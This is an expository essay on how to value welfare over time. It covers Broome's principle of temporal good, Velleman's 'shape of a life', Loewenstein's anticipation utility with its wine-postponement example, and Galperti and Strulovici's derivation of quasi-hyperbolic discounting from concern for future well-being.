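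Another defence is to revise the levels of welfare. Perhaps a second bad date is worse than the first because the person is already worn down. If welfare after two bad dates is (0, −20) instead of (0, 0), A is worse than B at date 2, and the principle implies that B is better. This revision is plausible for hunger or illness. But if we choose −20 only to fit the agent's choice, we can no longer use the principle to test choices.

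Weakening expected utility would not accommodate correlation aversion. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, derive rankings in Harsanyi's style from premises that allow all the axioms of expected utility to fail. The resulting rankings are still indifferent to whether people end up equally well off. If dates replace people, the rankings are indifferent between A, which always gives both dates the same welfare, and B, which never does. An egalitarian choosing for two people might prefer A for its equality, while a correlation-averse agent choosing for itself prefers B.

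### The shape of a life

David Velleman, in *Well-Being and Time* (1991), denies that the value of a life is built up from the value of its moments. He imagines one life that begins badly and steadily improves, and another that begins well and steadily declines. Even if both contain the same amount of momentary welfare, most people think the improving life is better.

A weighted sum can accommodate this judgement. The lives (20, 50, 80) and (80, 50, 20) both total 150, but weighting the three moments by 1, 1.1 and 1.2 gives 171 for the first and 159 for the second. An agent that values its prospects would also favour the improving life, because that life gives it more to look forward to. Neither explanation requires the shape of a life to have value in itself.

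In a harder case from Velleman, a couple are unhappy for ten years and then become happy because they learned from their troubles. In another version, one of them divorces and finds the same happiness with someone else. Velleman thinks the first story is better because the early years contributed to what came later instead of being wasted. But the levels of welfare could be the same in both stories. If they are, the total, its square root, and any other function of those levels alone will give both stories the same value.

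To turn the case into a gamble, suppose a scientist spends date 1 working on either project X or project Y, with equal chances, and at date 2 one of the two succeeds. In the first gamble, the project that succeeds is always the one she worked on. In the second, it is always the other one, through a lucky discovery. At each date, both gambles give an even chance of X or Y. So if the success is equally good for her at date 2 whether or not she worked on that project, the principle implies that the gambles are equally good overall, while Velleman's view favours the first.

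Defenders of the additive view can reply that success at date 2 is better if it follows years of work than if it comes by luck. If so, the two gambles don't offer the same chances of good at date 2, and the first is better by the principle. The added good could also belong to date 1. The philosopher Dale Dorsey defends a "time-of-desire" view, on which satisfying a desire benefits a person when she has the desire. On this view, a success at date 2 that the scientist wanted at date 1 would make date 1 better.

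Both replies keep the value of a life equal to the sum of the values of its moments, but they make the value of each moment depend on what happens at other times. Velleman would say that this is circular, because it counts the value of the life's story as part of the value of its moments. He distinguishes how well a person is doing at a moment from how well her life goes over time, and he holds that an animal that cannot care about how its life unfolds has only good and bad moments. If he is right, the additive model may suit such an animal better than it suits a person with plans.

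### Dates without a life

The principle compares gambles at every date, but a person might be alive at date 2 under one outcome and dead under another. It is not obvious which is better for her at date 2, being alive at level 5 or being dead, because if she is dead, nothing goes well or badly for her then.

Additive theorists usually reply by counting a date without life as 0. McCarthy and colleagues do something similar for populations. They treat nonexistence as a state a person could be in, and show that different ways of valuing it lead to quite different theories.

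Another way to value a life is to count a year as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds some critical level c, so that a year of welfare w contributes w − c. A critical level just above 0.1 avoids Schwarz's objection in *Aggregating utility across time* that eleven stages at 1 total more than a single stage at 10. With c = 0.5, the eleven stages score 5.5 and the single stage scores 9.5. But a year at 0.4 then makes a life worse, even though the year is mildly good.

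Schwarz prefers to give up separability. He treats the whole sequence of stages as the outcome of a series of choices, and its utility measures how strongly the agent prefers that sequence to others. This keeps Broome's first premise, that the ranking of gambles over whole lives satisfies the axioms, but discards the principle of temporal good. It also covers Velleman's cases and correlation aversion. However, it gives no guidance on which lives are better, whereas with the additive model we can calculate the value of a life from its parts.

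In *The Wellbeing of Future Generations*, one of his later works, Broome treats people's lifetimes as basic. He values ways the world might go by how well whole lives go, taking into account that people are born, live for a while and die. He presents the quality of life at particular times as an alternative approach.

Testing the principle requires gambles in which the level of welfare varies as well as the length of life. Death is permanent, so the chance of being alive at each date fixes the chance of every possible lifespan. If welfare is constant while the person is alive, two gambles with the same chance of being alive at every date are therefore the same gamble. Any utility function that rises with length of life can also be written as a sum over dates, by giving each year a weight equal to the utility it adds.

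### When good at a date depends on what the agent expects

All these replies depend on how we decide what belongs to a date. That decision also determines whether the principle supports expected total welfare or a model with a forward-looking term.

Two workers have the same pay and working conditions this year and, as it turns out, next year. One has a permanent contract, while the other has an even chance of losing her job at the end of this year. The first worker may seem to have the better year because her prospects are more secure. An advocate of total welfare can explain this by the second worker's anxiety or the plans she cannot make, which are ordinary parts of momentary welfare. If she neither worries nor changes her plans, it is much less clear that her year is worse. Counting her prospects as well as next year's pay could also count the same welfare twice.

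Suppose, however, that the agent's prospects do contribute to how good a date is. Let the good at date 1 be √(w_1 + E_1[w_2]), where E_1 is the agent's expectation after seeing w_1, and let the good at date 2 be √w_2. In gamble A, welfare is either 100 at both dates or 0 at both, so the good at date 1 is √200 or 0, which averages about 7.1. In gamble B, welfare is 100 at one date and 0 at the other, so the good at date 1 is always 10. The good at date 2 averages 5 in both gambles. If the agent ranks gambles at each date by expected good, B is better at date 1 and equally good at date 2. The principle of temporal good then implies that B is better, although the probabilities of each level of welfare at each date are the same in both gambles. Correlation aversion is therefore compatible with the principle if a date's good includes the agent's prospects.

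But the chances of welfare at each date then no longer fully describe a gamble. For example, if the good at a date includes the square root of expected later welfare, date 1 is better when G's coin stays hidden, even though each course of welfare has the same chance either way. Expected utility gives the same value to gambles with the same chances of the same outcomes, so Broome's second premise fails if outcomes include only welfare.

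We can restore the premise by including what the agent expects at each date in the description of the outcome. Harsanyi's theorem then gives a sum over dates again, but each term can depend on both present welfare and expected later welfare:

V = E[Σ_t v_t(w_t, E_t[Σ_{s>t} w_s])].

This has the form of the forward-looking model, with a function v_t that may differ between dates. The principle of temporal good is therefore consistent with both that model and total welfare. To derive the expected total from the principle, one must also assume that good at a date consists only of momentary welfare, that it rises linearly with utility, and that every date has equal weight.

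If the forward-looking term is a fixed fraction of expected later welfare, its average value does not depend on when the agent sees the coin. The probabilities of welfare outcomes are then enough to describe a gamble, and Harsanyi's theorem applies without reference to the agent's expectations.

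## Adding expected future welfare as a linear term

The simplest forward-looking term is a fixed fraction of the agent's expected future welfare. It is easy to confuse with a common formula that also includes the expected future but only calculates a discounted total.

### A discounted total, one step at a time

The formula sets overall well-being at date t equal to present welfare plus the discounted expectation of overall well-being at the next date:

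U_t = w_t + β E_t[U_{t+1}].

This agent may seem to value its prospects as well as its welfare. To see that it doesn't, substitute the formula for U_1 into the formula for U_0:

U_0 = w_0 + β E_0[w_1] + β² E_0[E_1[U_2]].

The last term contains what the agent expects, at date 0, to expect at date 1. By the law of iterated expectations, this is just what it expects at date 0, so E_0[E_1[U_2]] = E_0[U_2]. Repeating the substitution for every later date gives

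U_0 = E_0[Σ_s β^s w_s].

If the dates never end, the substitution always leaves a remainder, β^n E_0[U_n]. It shrinks to zero as n grows if β is below 1 and welfare stays within fixed bounds.

U_0 therefore gives every gamble the same value as the discounted total, so preferences between gambles don't change. For example, suppose gamble G pays 100 or nothing at date 2, depending on a fair coin flip, and β = 0.9. At date 1, U_1 is 45 if the coin is still hidden, and 90 or 0 if the agent has seen it. The expected value of U_1 at date 0 is 45 in both cases, so U_0 is 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

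The formula is useful because it breaks a long problem into short ones. Sargent and Stachurski solve a job-search problem by backward induction, starting at the last date and working back. Suppose an unemployed worker has two periods left, gets 40 in unemployment pay each period she doesn't work, and is equally likely to be offered 100 or 20 next period. Without discounting, rejecting today's offer is worth 40 now plus an average of 70 later, since she would turn down the 20 and collect 40 instead. An accepted wage lasts for both periods, so she should accept anything above 55.

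The formula also makes the agent time-consistent. At date 0 it wants its later self to choose whatever gives the highest U_1, and at date 1 it makes that choice.

### Anticipation at every date of waiting

An agent that feels anticipation gets something extra at each date. Let its felt welfare at date t be

F_t = w_t + a E_t[Σ_{s>t} w_s],

where a is a fixed positive number, and suppose it maximises the expected sum of F_t. Welfare at date s enters this sum once when it arrives. It also enters, multiplied by a, at each of the s dates from 0 to s − 1, when the agent is still looking forward to it. By the law of iterated expectations, the average of each E_t[w_s], as seen from date 0, is E_0[w_s]. Collecting the terms gives

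V = Σ_s (1 + a·s) E_0[w_s].

With a = 0.2, the weights at dates 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 1.2 and 1.4. G is worth 1.4 × 50 = 70, which is the expected 50 at date 2 plus 10 of anticipation at each of dates 0 and 1.

The extra weight can reverse a choice. An agent that maximises the plain total prefers a sure 55 at date 1 to G, which it values at 50. With the anticipation term, the agent values the sure 55 at 1.2 × 55 = 66 and G at 70, so it prefers G. The unemployed worker also becomes choosier. Accepting a wage W is now worth 2.2W and rejecting it is worth 40 + 1.2 × 70 = 124, so she holds out for at least 56.4.

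The agent's choice can depend on how far ahead the agent looks. In a version that Bushong (2025) teaches in *Behavioral Economics*, the agent anticipates only the next period's consumption. If that anticipation is again a fifth of the later welfare, dates 1 and 2 each have a weight of 1.2 at date 0. The agent then prefers the sure 55, which is worth 66, to G, which is worth 60.

### What the linear term leaves unchanged

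At any date t, the agent gives each course of welfare the utility Σ_{s≥t} (1 + a(s − t)) w_s and ranks gambles by their expected utility. Its preferences at each date therefore satisfy the axioms of expected utility.

The agent's attitude to risk in welfare at a single date is unchanged, because the same weight multiplies every outcome at that date. The agent isn't correlation-averse either. It values a 50-50 gamble between (100, 100) and (0, 0) at 130, the same as a 50-50 gamble between (100, 0) and (0, 100), where each pair gives welfare at dates 1 and 2.

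It also doesn't matter when the agent learns the outcome, unless the agent can act on the news. Anticipation at date 1 averages 10 whether the agent sees the result of G's coin flip then or later.

Gambles on the length of life do look different. In continuous time, with a = 0.2 a year, a life of T years at welfare 1 is worth T + 0.1T² to an agent with the anticipation term. An even chance of 10 or 32 years is then worth 77.2, the same as 23.2 years for certain, whereas under the plain total it is worth the same as 21 years for certain. The agent gives more weight to later years because it has longer to look forward to them, which an observer might mistake for enjoying risk.

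### Changing its mind as the date approaches

Suppose the sure payoff at date 1 is 59 instead of 55, and G's coin stays hidden until date 2. At date 0, the agent values the sure payoff at 1.2 × 59 = 70.8 and G at 70, so it plans to take the sure payoff. At date 1, the wait for the sure payoff is over, so it is worth 59. G still has one date of waiting left, so it is worth 1.2 × 50 = 60. The agent now prefers G, although it has learned nothing new.

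The agent is time-inconsistent because its weights depend on how long it still has to wait. At date 0, an expected 50 at date 2 is as good as 50 × 1.4/1.2, or about 58.3, at date 1. When date 1 arrives, it is as good as 60. The agent will therefore change its mind about any sure date-1 payoff between those two numbers. For example, at date 0 it prefers a sure 59 at date 1, but when date 1 arrives it prefers to wait for the expected 50. If it foresaw this, it would give up as much as 0.8 units of welfare at date 0 to bind itself to taking the 59.

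An agent with the anticipation term plans to enjoy something and then puts it off. *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption* (Loewenstein, 1987) called this pattern "reverse time inconsistency". Economists had mostly studied the opposite failure, in which people plan to save and then spend.

The agent can keep putting off the same pleasure. Suppose a bottle of wine would give welfare of 100 if the agent drank it today, and loses 12 per cent of its value each day. With a = 0.2, drinking it after n days is worth 100 × 0.88^n × (1 + 0.2n).

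| Days of waiting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value today | 100 | 105.6 | 108.4 | 109.0 | 107.9 | 98.1 |

The agent plans to drink the wine in three days. When that day comes, the wine would give 68.1, but waiting another three days raises its value to 74.3. The agent faces the same problem on a smaller scale each time, so it keeps postponing. After 30 days, the wine would give it only about 2.

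Loewenstein saw the same behaviour in children who hoard their Hallowe'en sweets until they have to throw them away, and in adults who save up bottles of wine or days of holiday. He gave two reasons why most people eventually open the bottle. Reservations and arrangements with friends commit them to a plan. Also, someone who has already broken one plan may not believe the next, and so has nothing to savour in advance and no reason to wait.

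An agent that predicts its own delays behaves differently. According to *Anticipatory Consumptions*, a paper in *Management Science*, naive people put off what they desire and bring forward what they dislike, while the behaviour of people who foresee their future preferences generally follows a cycle. The wine example shows how a cycle can arise. Suppose the agent must drink the wine by day 30. On each day from 24 to 29, waiting until day 30 is better than drinking at once. But on day 23 the deadline is seven days away, and waiting until then is worth only 98.1 per cent as much as drinking at once. An agent that knows it won't drink between days 24 and 29 therefore drinks on day 23 if it still has the bottle. By the same reasoning it would drink on days 16, 9 and 2, so it opens the bottle on day 2.

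The effect could extend to a whole economy. *Anticipation of Future Consumption, Excessive Savings, and Long-Run Growth* (Schünemann, Strulik and Trimborn, 2023) adds anticipation to a model of economic growth in which people cannot commit to their plans. In the model, people save more than they intended to, which raises growth but lowers welfare.

### Kisses, shocks and restaurant dinners

Loewenstein asked 30 students how much they would pay for a kiss from a film star of their choice, either now or after a delay. On average, they would pay about 1.8 times as much for a kiss in three days as for an immediate one, but only about 0.6 times as much for a kiss in ten years. They would also pay more to avoid an electric shock in a year than to avoid one now. The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, but ordinary discounting predicts the opposite for both the three-day kiss and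 the delayed shock.

The weight 1 + a·s alone can't explain why the kiss loses value over ten years, because it keeps rising as s grows. In Loewenstein's model, anticipation is weaker when the event is further away, and the agent discounts all its feelings, including anticipation. In a simplified version, each day of delay multiplies both the strength of anticipation and the discount factor by β, so the weight on welfare n days away is (1 + a·n)β^n. This weight rises at first if β(1 + a) is above 1, and eventually falls.

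With a = 0.2 and β = 0.88, these weights match the values in the wine example, so the best time for a short pleasure is three days away. For a pain, they reproduce a habit that Loewenstein describes. An agent that has to see a dentist within six days prefers to go today, since a short wait adds more dread than discounting removes, but it would rather wait if it can put the visit off for a week or more.

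Another of Loewenstein's surveys is harder to reconcile with a linear term. Of 37 students, 84 per cent preferred a dinner at a French restaurant next weekend to the same dinner this weekend. When both options also included a lobster dinner two weekends away, 57 per cent preferred the French dinner this weekend. In the linear model, the lobster dinner adds the same amount to both options, so it cannot change which is better, but at least 41 per cent of the students must have switched. Loewenstein's explanation is that the lobster dinner already gives people something to look forward to next weekend, so they would rather use the French dinner to improve this one. This explanation requires each extra unit of felt welfare on a given date to be worth less than the last.

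### Selves who savour

Cosaert and Potoms (2024), in *Intertemporal Consumption with Anticipating, Remembering, and Experiencing Selves*, looked for anticipation in ordinary household spending. They model a consumer as a bargain between three selves. One values consumption in advance, another values it in memory, and the third values it when it happens. Leaving out memory, the consumer at date τ maximises

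Σ_{t≥τ} [ω(τ) D(t − τ) u_A(c_t) + u_E(c_t)],

where c_t is consumption at date t, and u_A and u_E are its values in anticipation and in experience. D increases with the time left for savouring, and ω is the bargaining power of the anticipating self. If D simply counts periods, the value of anticipation grows in a straight line with the wait, as it does in the weight 1 + a·s.

Cosaert and Potoms prove that such a consumer is not generally time-consistent. As a treat comes closer, there is less time left to savour it, so the consumer has a reason to reduce it or postpone it further. They also find that, to restore consistency, the anticipating self must gain bargaining power over time at exactly the rate that offsets the loss of savouring, so that ω(τ)D(t − τ) depends only on the date of consumption, t. They point to experiments in which people preferred improvement more strongly over short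 periods than over long ones.

Only a D that grows by the same percentage with each period of waiting can meet this condition, so a straight-line D cannot. Cosaert and Potoms use such a percentage-growth D in their tests. An agent with linear weights could stay consistent by always using its weights from date 0. At date 1, it would still value the 59 at 70.8 and G at 70, and would keep to its plan. But its value for the 59 would then include anticipation that is already in the past.

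Cosaert and Potoms used a survey of Spanish households between 1985 and 1996. They compiled 2,052 records, each covering a household's spending on eight kinds of goods over four quarters, and checked whether any well-behaved utility functions could have produced each record. A flexible model can fit almost anything, so they also tested the models on randomly generated spending. They scored each model by adding the share of households that fit it to the share of random spending that did not, then subtracting 1.

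| What the consumer values | Singles who fit | Couples who fit | Random spending rejected | Score (singles, couples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience only | 9% | 4% | 95% | 0.05, −0.01 |
| Experience and anticipation | 49% | 46% | 77% | 0.27, 0.23 |
| Experience and memory | 82% | 80% | 30% | 0.12, 0.10 |
| All three | 95% | 96% | 12% | 0.07, 0.09 |

The anticipation model gets the best score, while ordinary exponential discounting scores only 0.13 for singles and −0.03 for couples. Among the households that fit the anticipation model, spending on restaurants rose the most over the four quarters. Spending on cinema and long-distance travel also rose, but spending on milk, coffee and tobacco did not rise significantly.

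This is weaker evidence for savouring than the scores suggest. Only 8 per cent of the records fit the anticipation model but not the memory model, whereas almost 42 per cent fit the memory model but not the anticipation model. The anticipation model typically predicts rising consumption, so we should expect some upward trend among the households that fit it, although the differences between goods are still informative. The main test also assumes that households foresee their income and future prices, so it doesn't cover gambles. When Cosaert and Potoms relaxed this assumption to allow fairly large surprises, the scores for anticipation fell to 0.02 and 0.03.

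### Is it double counting?

With a = 0.2, welfare 50 dates from now counts eleven times as much as the same welfare today. The agent will enjoy that future welfare only once, so a critic can object that the agent has counted one good eleven times.

An advocate of the term can reply that the other ten parts are pleasures of their own, spread over 50 dates of waiting. Bentham included pleasures and pains of anticipation in utility, and the economist William Stanley Jevons listed anticipation as a source of feeling alongside memory and present sensation. The pleasure of anticipating an event can also occur without the pleasure of the event itself, and vice versa. Someone who looks forward to a holiday for a month and has to cancel it on the last day has still had a more pleasant month than they otherwise would have, and a surprise holiday is enjoyable without any anticipation.

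This reply is convincing when the agent feels the anticipation and w_t leaves it out. But suppose a person rates Monday at 12, including 2 for looking forward to a Friday dinner that will be worth 10. Adding 0.2 × 10 to Monday's rating counts the anticipation twice. Kahneman and colleagues avoid this because their measure of each moment already includes anticipation. Their approach and the sum of F_t can give the same total.

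The objection is stronger when an agent feels nothing in advance but still adds a fraction of later welfare to its welfare at each date. The prospect doesn't make its wait any more pleasant. A defender would have to say that good prospects benefit the agent even when they don't affect its experience. But it is hard to see why this benefit should double when the wait doubles, unless the later welfare is being counted again.

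Counting felt anticipation as welfare also has the awkward consequence that an agent can do better by deceiving itself for ever. The agent that always plans to drink its wine in three days, and never does, gets 13.6 of anticipation on the first day, and this amount falls by 12 per cent each day. Over time it adds up to about 114, more than the 109 the agent would get from drinking the wine on day 3 as planned. The weight 1 + a·s doesn't apply here, because its derivation assumes that the agent correctly predicts what it will do. An advocate can accept that a daydream is worth something even if it never comes true, but the plain total is zero if nobody drinks the bottle.

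Choices about timing may not reveal whether someone who puts off a pleasure is savouring it or cares more about later dates. Cosaert and Potoms show that their model looks like one with an unusual pattern of discounting if people value a good in the same way in anticipation, experience and memory. Loewenstein's students valued a delayed kiss more highly but discounted sums of money in the usual way. This hints that feelings matter, because a general preference for later dates should have affected both. However, Loewenstein points out that people who can save and borrow have a reason to discount money at the market rate of interest, whatever they feel while they wait.

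## Caring about overall well-being at every later date

An agent with a linear anticipation term looks forward to later momentary welfare. It could instead look forward to its later overall well-being, U_t, which includes how it will then regard its own future. Galperti and Strulovici (2013) argue in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency* that an agent must do this to look forward in a logically consistent way. They also prove that such an agent will not always keep to its plans.

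### A trip to Hawaii

Suppose you have just won a trip to Hawaii that starts in two weeks. The trip is worth 100, nothing else happens in the meantime, and dates are one week apart. Under the discounted total, with the discount factor written as δ instead of β, your overall well-being is δ² × 100 today and δ × 100 next week. If δ = 0.9, that is 81 today and 90 next week, so you are already well off a week before you leave.

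Galperti and Strulovici ask whether you take account of that 90 today. If you think of next week only as a week in which nothing happens, you are treating your future self as short-sighted, although next week you will be looking forward to the trip. If you instead care today about this week's welfare and next week's overall well-being, then U_0 = w_0 + δU_1. This is consistent, but it means you care about being in Hawaii only because it makes you better off the week before. They see no reason why you shouldn't also care directly about yourself on the beach.

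They therefore let overall well-being depend on well-being at every later date,

U_t = V(c_t, U_{t+1}, U_{t+2}, …),

where c_t is consumption at date t, which yields momentary welfare w_t. An agent is "fully forward-looking" if all the later levels of well-being matter to it directly. Later consumption matters only through the well-being it brings. If two courses offer the same consumption now and the same overall well-being at every later date, the agent is indifferent between them.

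Suppose U_t = w_t + 0.6U_{t+1} + 0.2U_{t+2}. Your well-being is 100 during the trip and 60 the week before. Today it is 0.6 × 60 + 0.2 × 100 = 56, of which 36 comes from next week's well-being and 20 directly from the week of the trip.

Galperti and Strulovici distinguish caring about overall well-being at every later date from the felt anticipation that Loewenstein studied. Their agent simply cares about its future and correctly predicts that it will keep caring.

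### Why the agent changes its plans

Suppose the agent's preferences stay the same over time, so the same function V applies at every date and the agent correctly predicts its later well-being. Galperti and Strulovici prove that the agent is then time-consistent if and only if V depends only on present consumption and well-being at the next date, and increases with well-being at the next date.

Such an agent is consistent because, with today's consumption fixed, at both dates it wants the highest possible U_1. An agent that maximises a discounted total is consistent for the same reason.

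No other agent is consistent. If two courses have the same c_0 and the same U_1 but different levels of well-being from date 2 on, the agent will be indifferent between them at date 1, so a consistent agent must also be indifferent at date 0. Changing U_2, U_3 and so on while c_0 and U_1 stay fixed therefore never changes U_0, which means that V does not depend on them.

The agent with weights of 0.6 and 0.2 can fail to follow its own plans. Suppose that at date 1 it can give up 7 units of welfare to gain 10 at date 2. At date 1 it refuses, because the trade lowers U_1 by 7 − 6 = 1. At date 0 it wants its later self to accept, because the fall in U_1 lowers U_0 by only 0.6, while the rise of 10 in U_2 raises U_0 by 2.

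This agent is inconsistent because, when it chooses at date 1, date 0 is in the past and it no longer counts the choice's effect on its well-being at date 0. Economists often explain inconsistency by temptation or by preferences that change over time, but this agent's preferences never change, and it looks further ahead than an agent that maximises a discounted total.

### Counting the routes from one date to another

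To compare this agent with one that adds up welfare, we need to translate its concern for later well-being into weights on momentary welfare. Let

U_t = w_t + Σ_k q_k U_{t+k},

where q_k is the weight on overall well-being k dates ahead, and let d_n be the resulting weight on momentary welfare n dates ahead. Welfare at date 2 affects U_0 directly, with weight q_2, and also by way of U_1, with weight q_1 × q_1. The first three weights are

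- d_1 = q_1
- d_2 = q_2 + q_1²
- d_3 = q_3 + 2q_1q_2 + q_1³.

In general, d_n is a sum over all forward routes from date 0 to date n. Each route contributes the product of the weights on its jumps. There are 2^(n−1) routes, because a route can stop at or skip each of the n − 1 dates in between.

Sáez-Martí and Weibull (2002), in *Discounting and Future Selves*, give a biological example. Suppose a parent weights descendants' overall well-being by genetic kinship: 1/2 for a child, 1/4 for a grandchild, 1/8 for a great-grandchild, and so on. The parent's weight on the great-grandchild's momentary welfare is then d_3 = 1/8 + 2 × 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/2. The weight on momentary welfare is also 1/2 for every other descendant, however remote.

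Sáez-Martí and Weibull also show the reverse, that any set of weights on momentary welfare corresponds to exactly one set of weights on overall well-being, starting with q_1 = d_1 and q_2 = d_2 − d_1². For a discounted total, d_1 = δ and d_2 = δ², so q_2 is zero, as are all later weights.

Some weights on well-being can be negative. Suppose an agent values present welfare fully, the next date's welfare at 0.8, and nothing after that. Then q_2 = 0 − 0.64 = −0.64. At date 0, the agent cares about U_1 but not about welfare at date 2. Because U_1 includes welfare at date 2, the agent needs a negative weight on U_2 to cancel that part. Sáez-Martí and Weibull describe negative weights as "spite" towards a future self. They prove that no weight is negative if the ratio d_n/d_{n−1} never falls as n increases.

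The linear anticipation term fails this condition because its weights, 1 + a·n, give q_2 = (1 + 2a) − (1 + a)² = −a². The sign of q_2 explains why an agent that savours a pleasure and a fully forward-looking agent with positive weights change their minds in opposite directions. At date 0, welfare at date 2 counts d_2/d_1 times as much as welfare at date 1, but at date 1 it counts d_1 times as much. If q_2 is positive, d_2/d_1 is greater than d_1, so the agent plans to wait for the later payoff but becomes less willing to wait when the earlier one is available. If q_2 is negative, the agent becomes more willing to wait and may put the pleasure off again.

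### Quasi-hyperbolic discounting

The route-counting formula has a simple result when the weights on well-being shrink by a fixed factor α, between 0 and 1:

U_t = w_t + γ Σ_{k≥1} α^k U_{t+k}.

Here γ is a positive number that scales all future well-being. Every route to a date n steps ahead covers the same distance, so it contributes α^n, along with one γ for each jump. The final jump always contributes one γ. Each date in between contributes another γ if the route stops there and a factor of 1 if it doesn't. Adding up all the routes gives

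d_n = γ(1 + γ)^(n−1) α^n = [γ/(1 + γ)] × [α(1 + γ)]^n.

The agent's overall well-being is therefore

U_t = w_t + β Σ_{k≥1} δ^k w_{t+k}, with β = γ/(1 + γ) and δ = α(1 + γ).

This is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies welfare by δ for each period of delay and also multiplies all future welfare by β, which is less than 1. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed the formula in 1968 for generations that care more about their own consumption than about that of any later generation. David Laibson applied it to individuals in 1997 because it roughly fits the finding that people discount more steeply over short delays than over long ones.

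Galperti and Strulovici use β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, which Laibson and two colleagues estimated from people's consumption choices over their lives. These values imply γ = 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33 and α = 0.95/3.33 ≈ 0.285.

| Dates ahead | Weight on overall well-being | Weight on momentary welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.632 |
| 3 | 0.054 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.570 |

The agent discounts well-being steeply but welfare only mildly, because most of the weight on distant welfare comes through well-being at the dates in between. Of the 0.632 weight on welfare at date 2, 0.442 comes through well-being at date 1.

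If the dates never end, γ must be below a limit. When welfare is 1 at every date, U is the same at every date and satisfies U = 1 + γ[α/(1 − α)]U. This equation has a finite positive solution only if γ < (1 − α)/α, which is equivalent to δ < 1. With α = 0.285, the limit is about 2.51, so γ can be 2.33, which gives a U of 14.3. If γ were 2.6, the sum would grow without bound.

If there is a last date, δ can exceed 1. With α = 0.6 and γ = 1, the agent gives less weight to well-being the further away it is, but its weights on momentary welfare one to four dates ahead rise from 0.6 to 0.72, 0.86 and 1.04. It would rather have a pleasure four dates from now than today, and a necessary colonoscopy tomorrow than at any later date. Galperti and Strulovici conclude that people may want to save pleasures for later and get pains over with even if they have no separate taste for anticipation.

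*Anticipations and Endogenous Present Bias* (2015) interprets γ as the vividness of future well-being and lets the agent invest in making its future more vivid, which raises both β and δ. The paper cites a 2009 study by Burks and colleagues in which people with higher cognitive skills were both less biased towards the present and more patient. This fits the theory, but people could also differ in β and δ for unrelated reasons. Choices between courses that are certain to happen cannot distinguish an agent that cares about later well-being from one that simply discounts with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, because both choose the same courses.

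### A gamble that wins at date 0 and loses at date 1

The theory covers only courses that are certain, or "deterministic", as Galperti and Strulovici call them in *Pure Altruism and Time Inconsistency*. The simplest way to extend it to gambles is to replace each later level of well-being with its expectation:

U_t = w_t + γ Σ_{k≥1} α^k E_t[U_{t+k}].

By the law of iterated expectations, the routes add up as before, so

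U_t = w_t + β Σ_{k≥1} δ^k E_t[w_{t+k}].

The extended agent, like the agent with a linear anticipation term, has no aversion to risk in welfare at a single date, no correlation aversion, and no preference for early or late news for its own sake.

Suppose β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, and the agent can choose between a sure 50 at date 1 and an even chance of 130 or 0 at date 2. The gamble's expected welfare is 65. At date 0, the sure payoff is worth 0.665 × 50 = 33.3 and the gamble is worth 0.632 × 65 = 41.1, so the agent plans to gamble. At date 1, the sure payoff is worth 50 and the gamble is worth 0.665 × 65 = 43.2, so the agent takes the 50.

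The weights on well-being explain the reversal. At date 0, the agent expects the gamble to lower its well-being at date 1 by 50 − 43.2 = 6.8. But it also cares directly about its well-being at date 2, which it expects to be 65 with the gamble and 0 without it. Once date 1 arrives, the agent chooses by U_1 alone. If it foresaw this, it would give up to 7.8 units of welfare at date 0 to bind itself to the gamble.

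The agent's reversal doesn't depend on risk. If we replace the gamble with a sure 65 at date 2, every number stays the same and the agent still reverses its choice. It does so for any sure payoff at date 1 between 43.2 and 61.75, regardless of the gamble's spread. If both payoffs come at the same date, the agent always takes the gamble. An observer who saw only the choice at date 1 could easily mistake the agent for risk-averse, because it turned down an expected 65 for a sure 50.

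A discounter with β = 1 and δ = 0.95 prefers the gamble at both dates. At date 1, it values the gamble at 61.75.

### Grandmothers, sons and granddaughters

The mathematics comes from the study of altruism between generations. In 1968, Richard Zeckhauser and Stephen Fels derived weights on the momentary utility of later generations from concern for their total utility. In a 2005 article, Sáez-Martí and Weibull gave the general link between the weights on total utility and those on momentary utility, along with the formulas for β and δ. Galperti and Strulovici added axioms from which the preferences follow.

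In 1983 David Pearce studied a finite series of generations that share a cake and care about one another's well-being. He showed that any division they reach without cooperating is inefficient. As Galperti and Strulovici explain, his result left open whether the generations merely fail to coordinate or have conflicting goals. Their theorem implies that the goals conflict.

*A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism* (Galperti and Strulovici, 2017) illustrates the conflict with a family. A grandmother cares about her son's well-being, which depends partly on his daughter's, and she also cares about her granddaughter directly. So she thinks her son should leave his daughter more than he wants to, but in his place she would keep as much for herself as he does. If she cared about her granddaughter only through her son, she would agree with him, as in the discounted total.

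One of their axioms describes what happens if the son dies. Suppose the grandmother believes her son is indifferent between two courses, and she prefers one of them for the sake of later descendants. With the son gone and everyone else a step closer to her, she should still prefer it. This axiom and several others lead to

U_0 = w_0 + Σ_{k≥1} α^k G(U_k),

where G is an increasing function. If G is a straight line, we are back to quasi-hyperbolic discounting. If G is concave, the weight on a descendant's welfare depends on how well off the other descendants are. A generation that learns its descendants will be poorer than it expected then becomes more willing to make sacrifices for them.

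Present bias depends on whom each generation cares about. In Galperti and Strulovici's model, generations care only about those who come after them. In *Future-biased intergenerational altruism*, Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2017) find a bias toward the future if generations overlap and people care about the well-being of their immediate ancestors as well as their immediate descendants.

### Does the discounting agent overlook anything?

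A defender of the discounted total can accept the formula U_0 = w_0 + δU_1 and deny that anything is missing from it. Galperti and Strulovici object that this agent cares about the trip to Hawaii only through its effect on next week's total, U_1. But the same preferences can also be written as w_0 + δw_1 + δ²w_2, which gives the week of the trip its own weight. Both formulas describe the same choices, so the choices can't show which formula describes the agent's reasons.

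Sáez-Martí and Weibull say that an agent that cares about its later momentary welfare but not about its later total utility seems to suffer from "second-order myopia". The defender can reply that the agent isn't short-sighted. It knows that next week it will value the trip at 90, but it treats that 90 as a measure of the good that will begin when the plane lands, rather than as something good that happens next week.

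The argument therefore depends on whether overall well-being at a date benefits the agent at that date. Galperti and Strulovici say it combines the pleasure of present consumption with a "purely mental satisfaction" from future well-being. If the traveller has this satisfaction in the week before the trip, it is hard to distinguish from the anticipation that Galperti and Strulovici set aside. If not, the model is open to the same double-counting objection as a linear term without felt anticipation.

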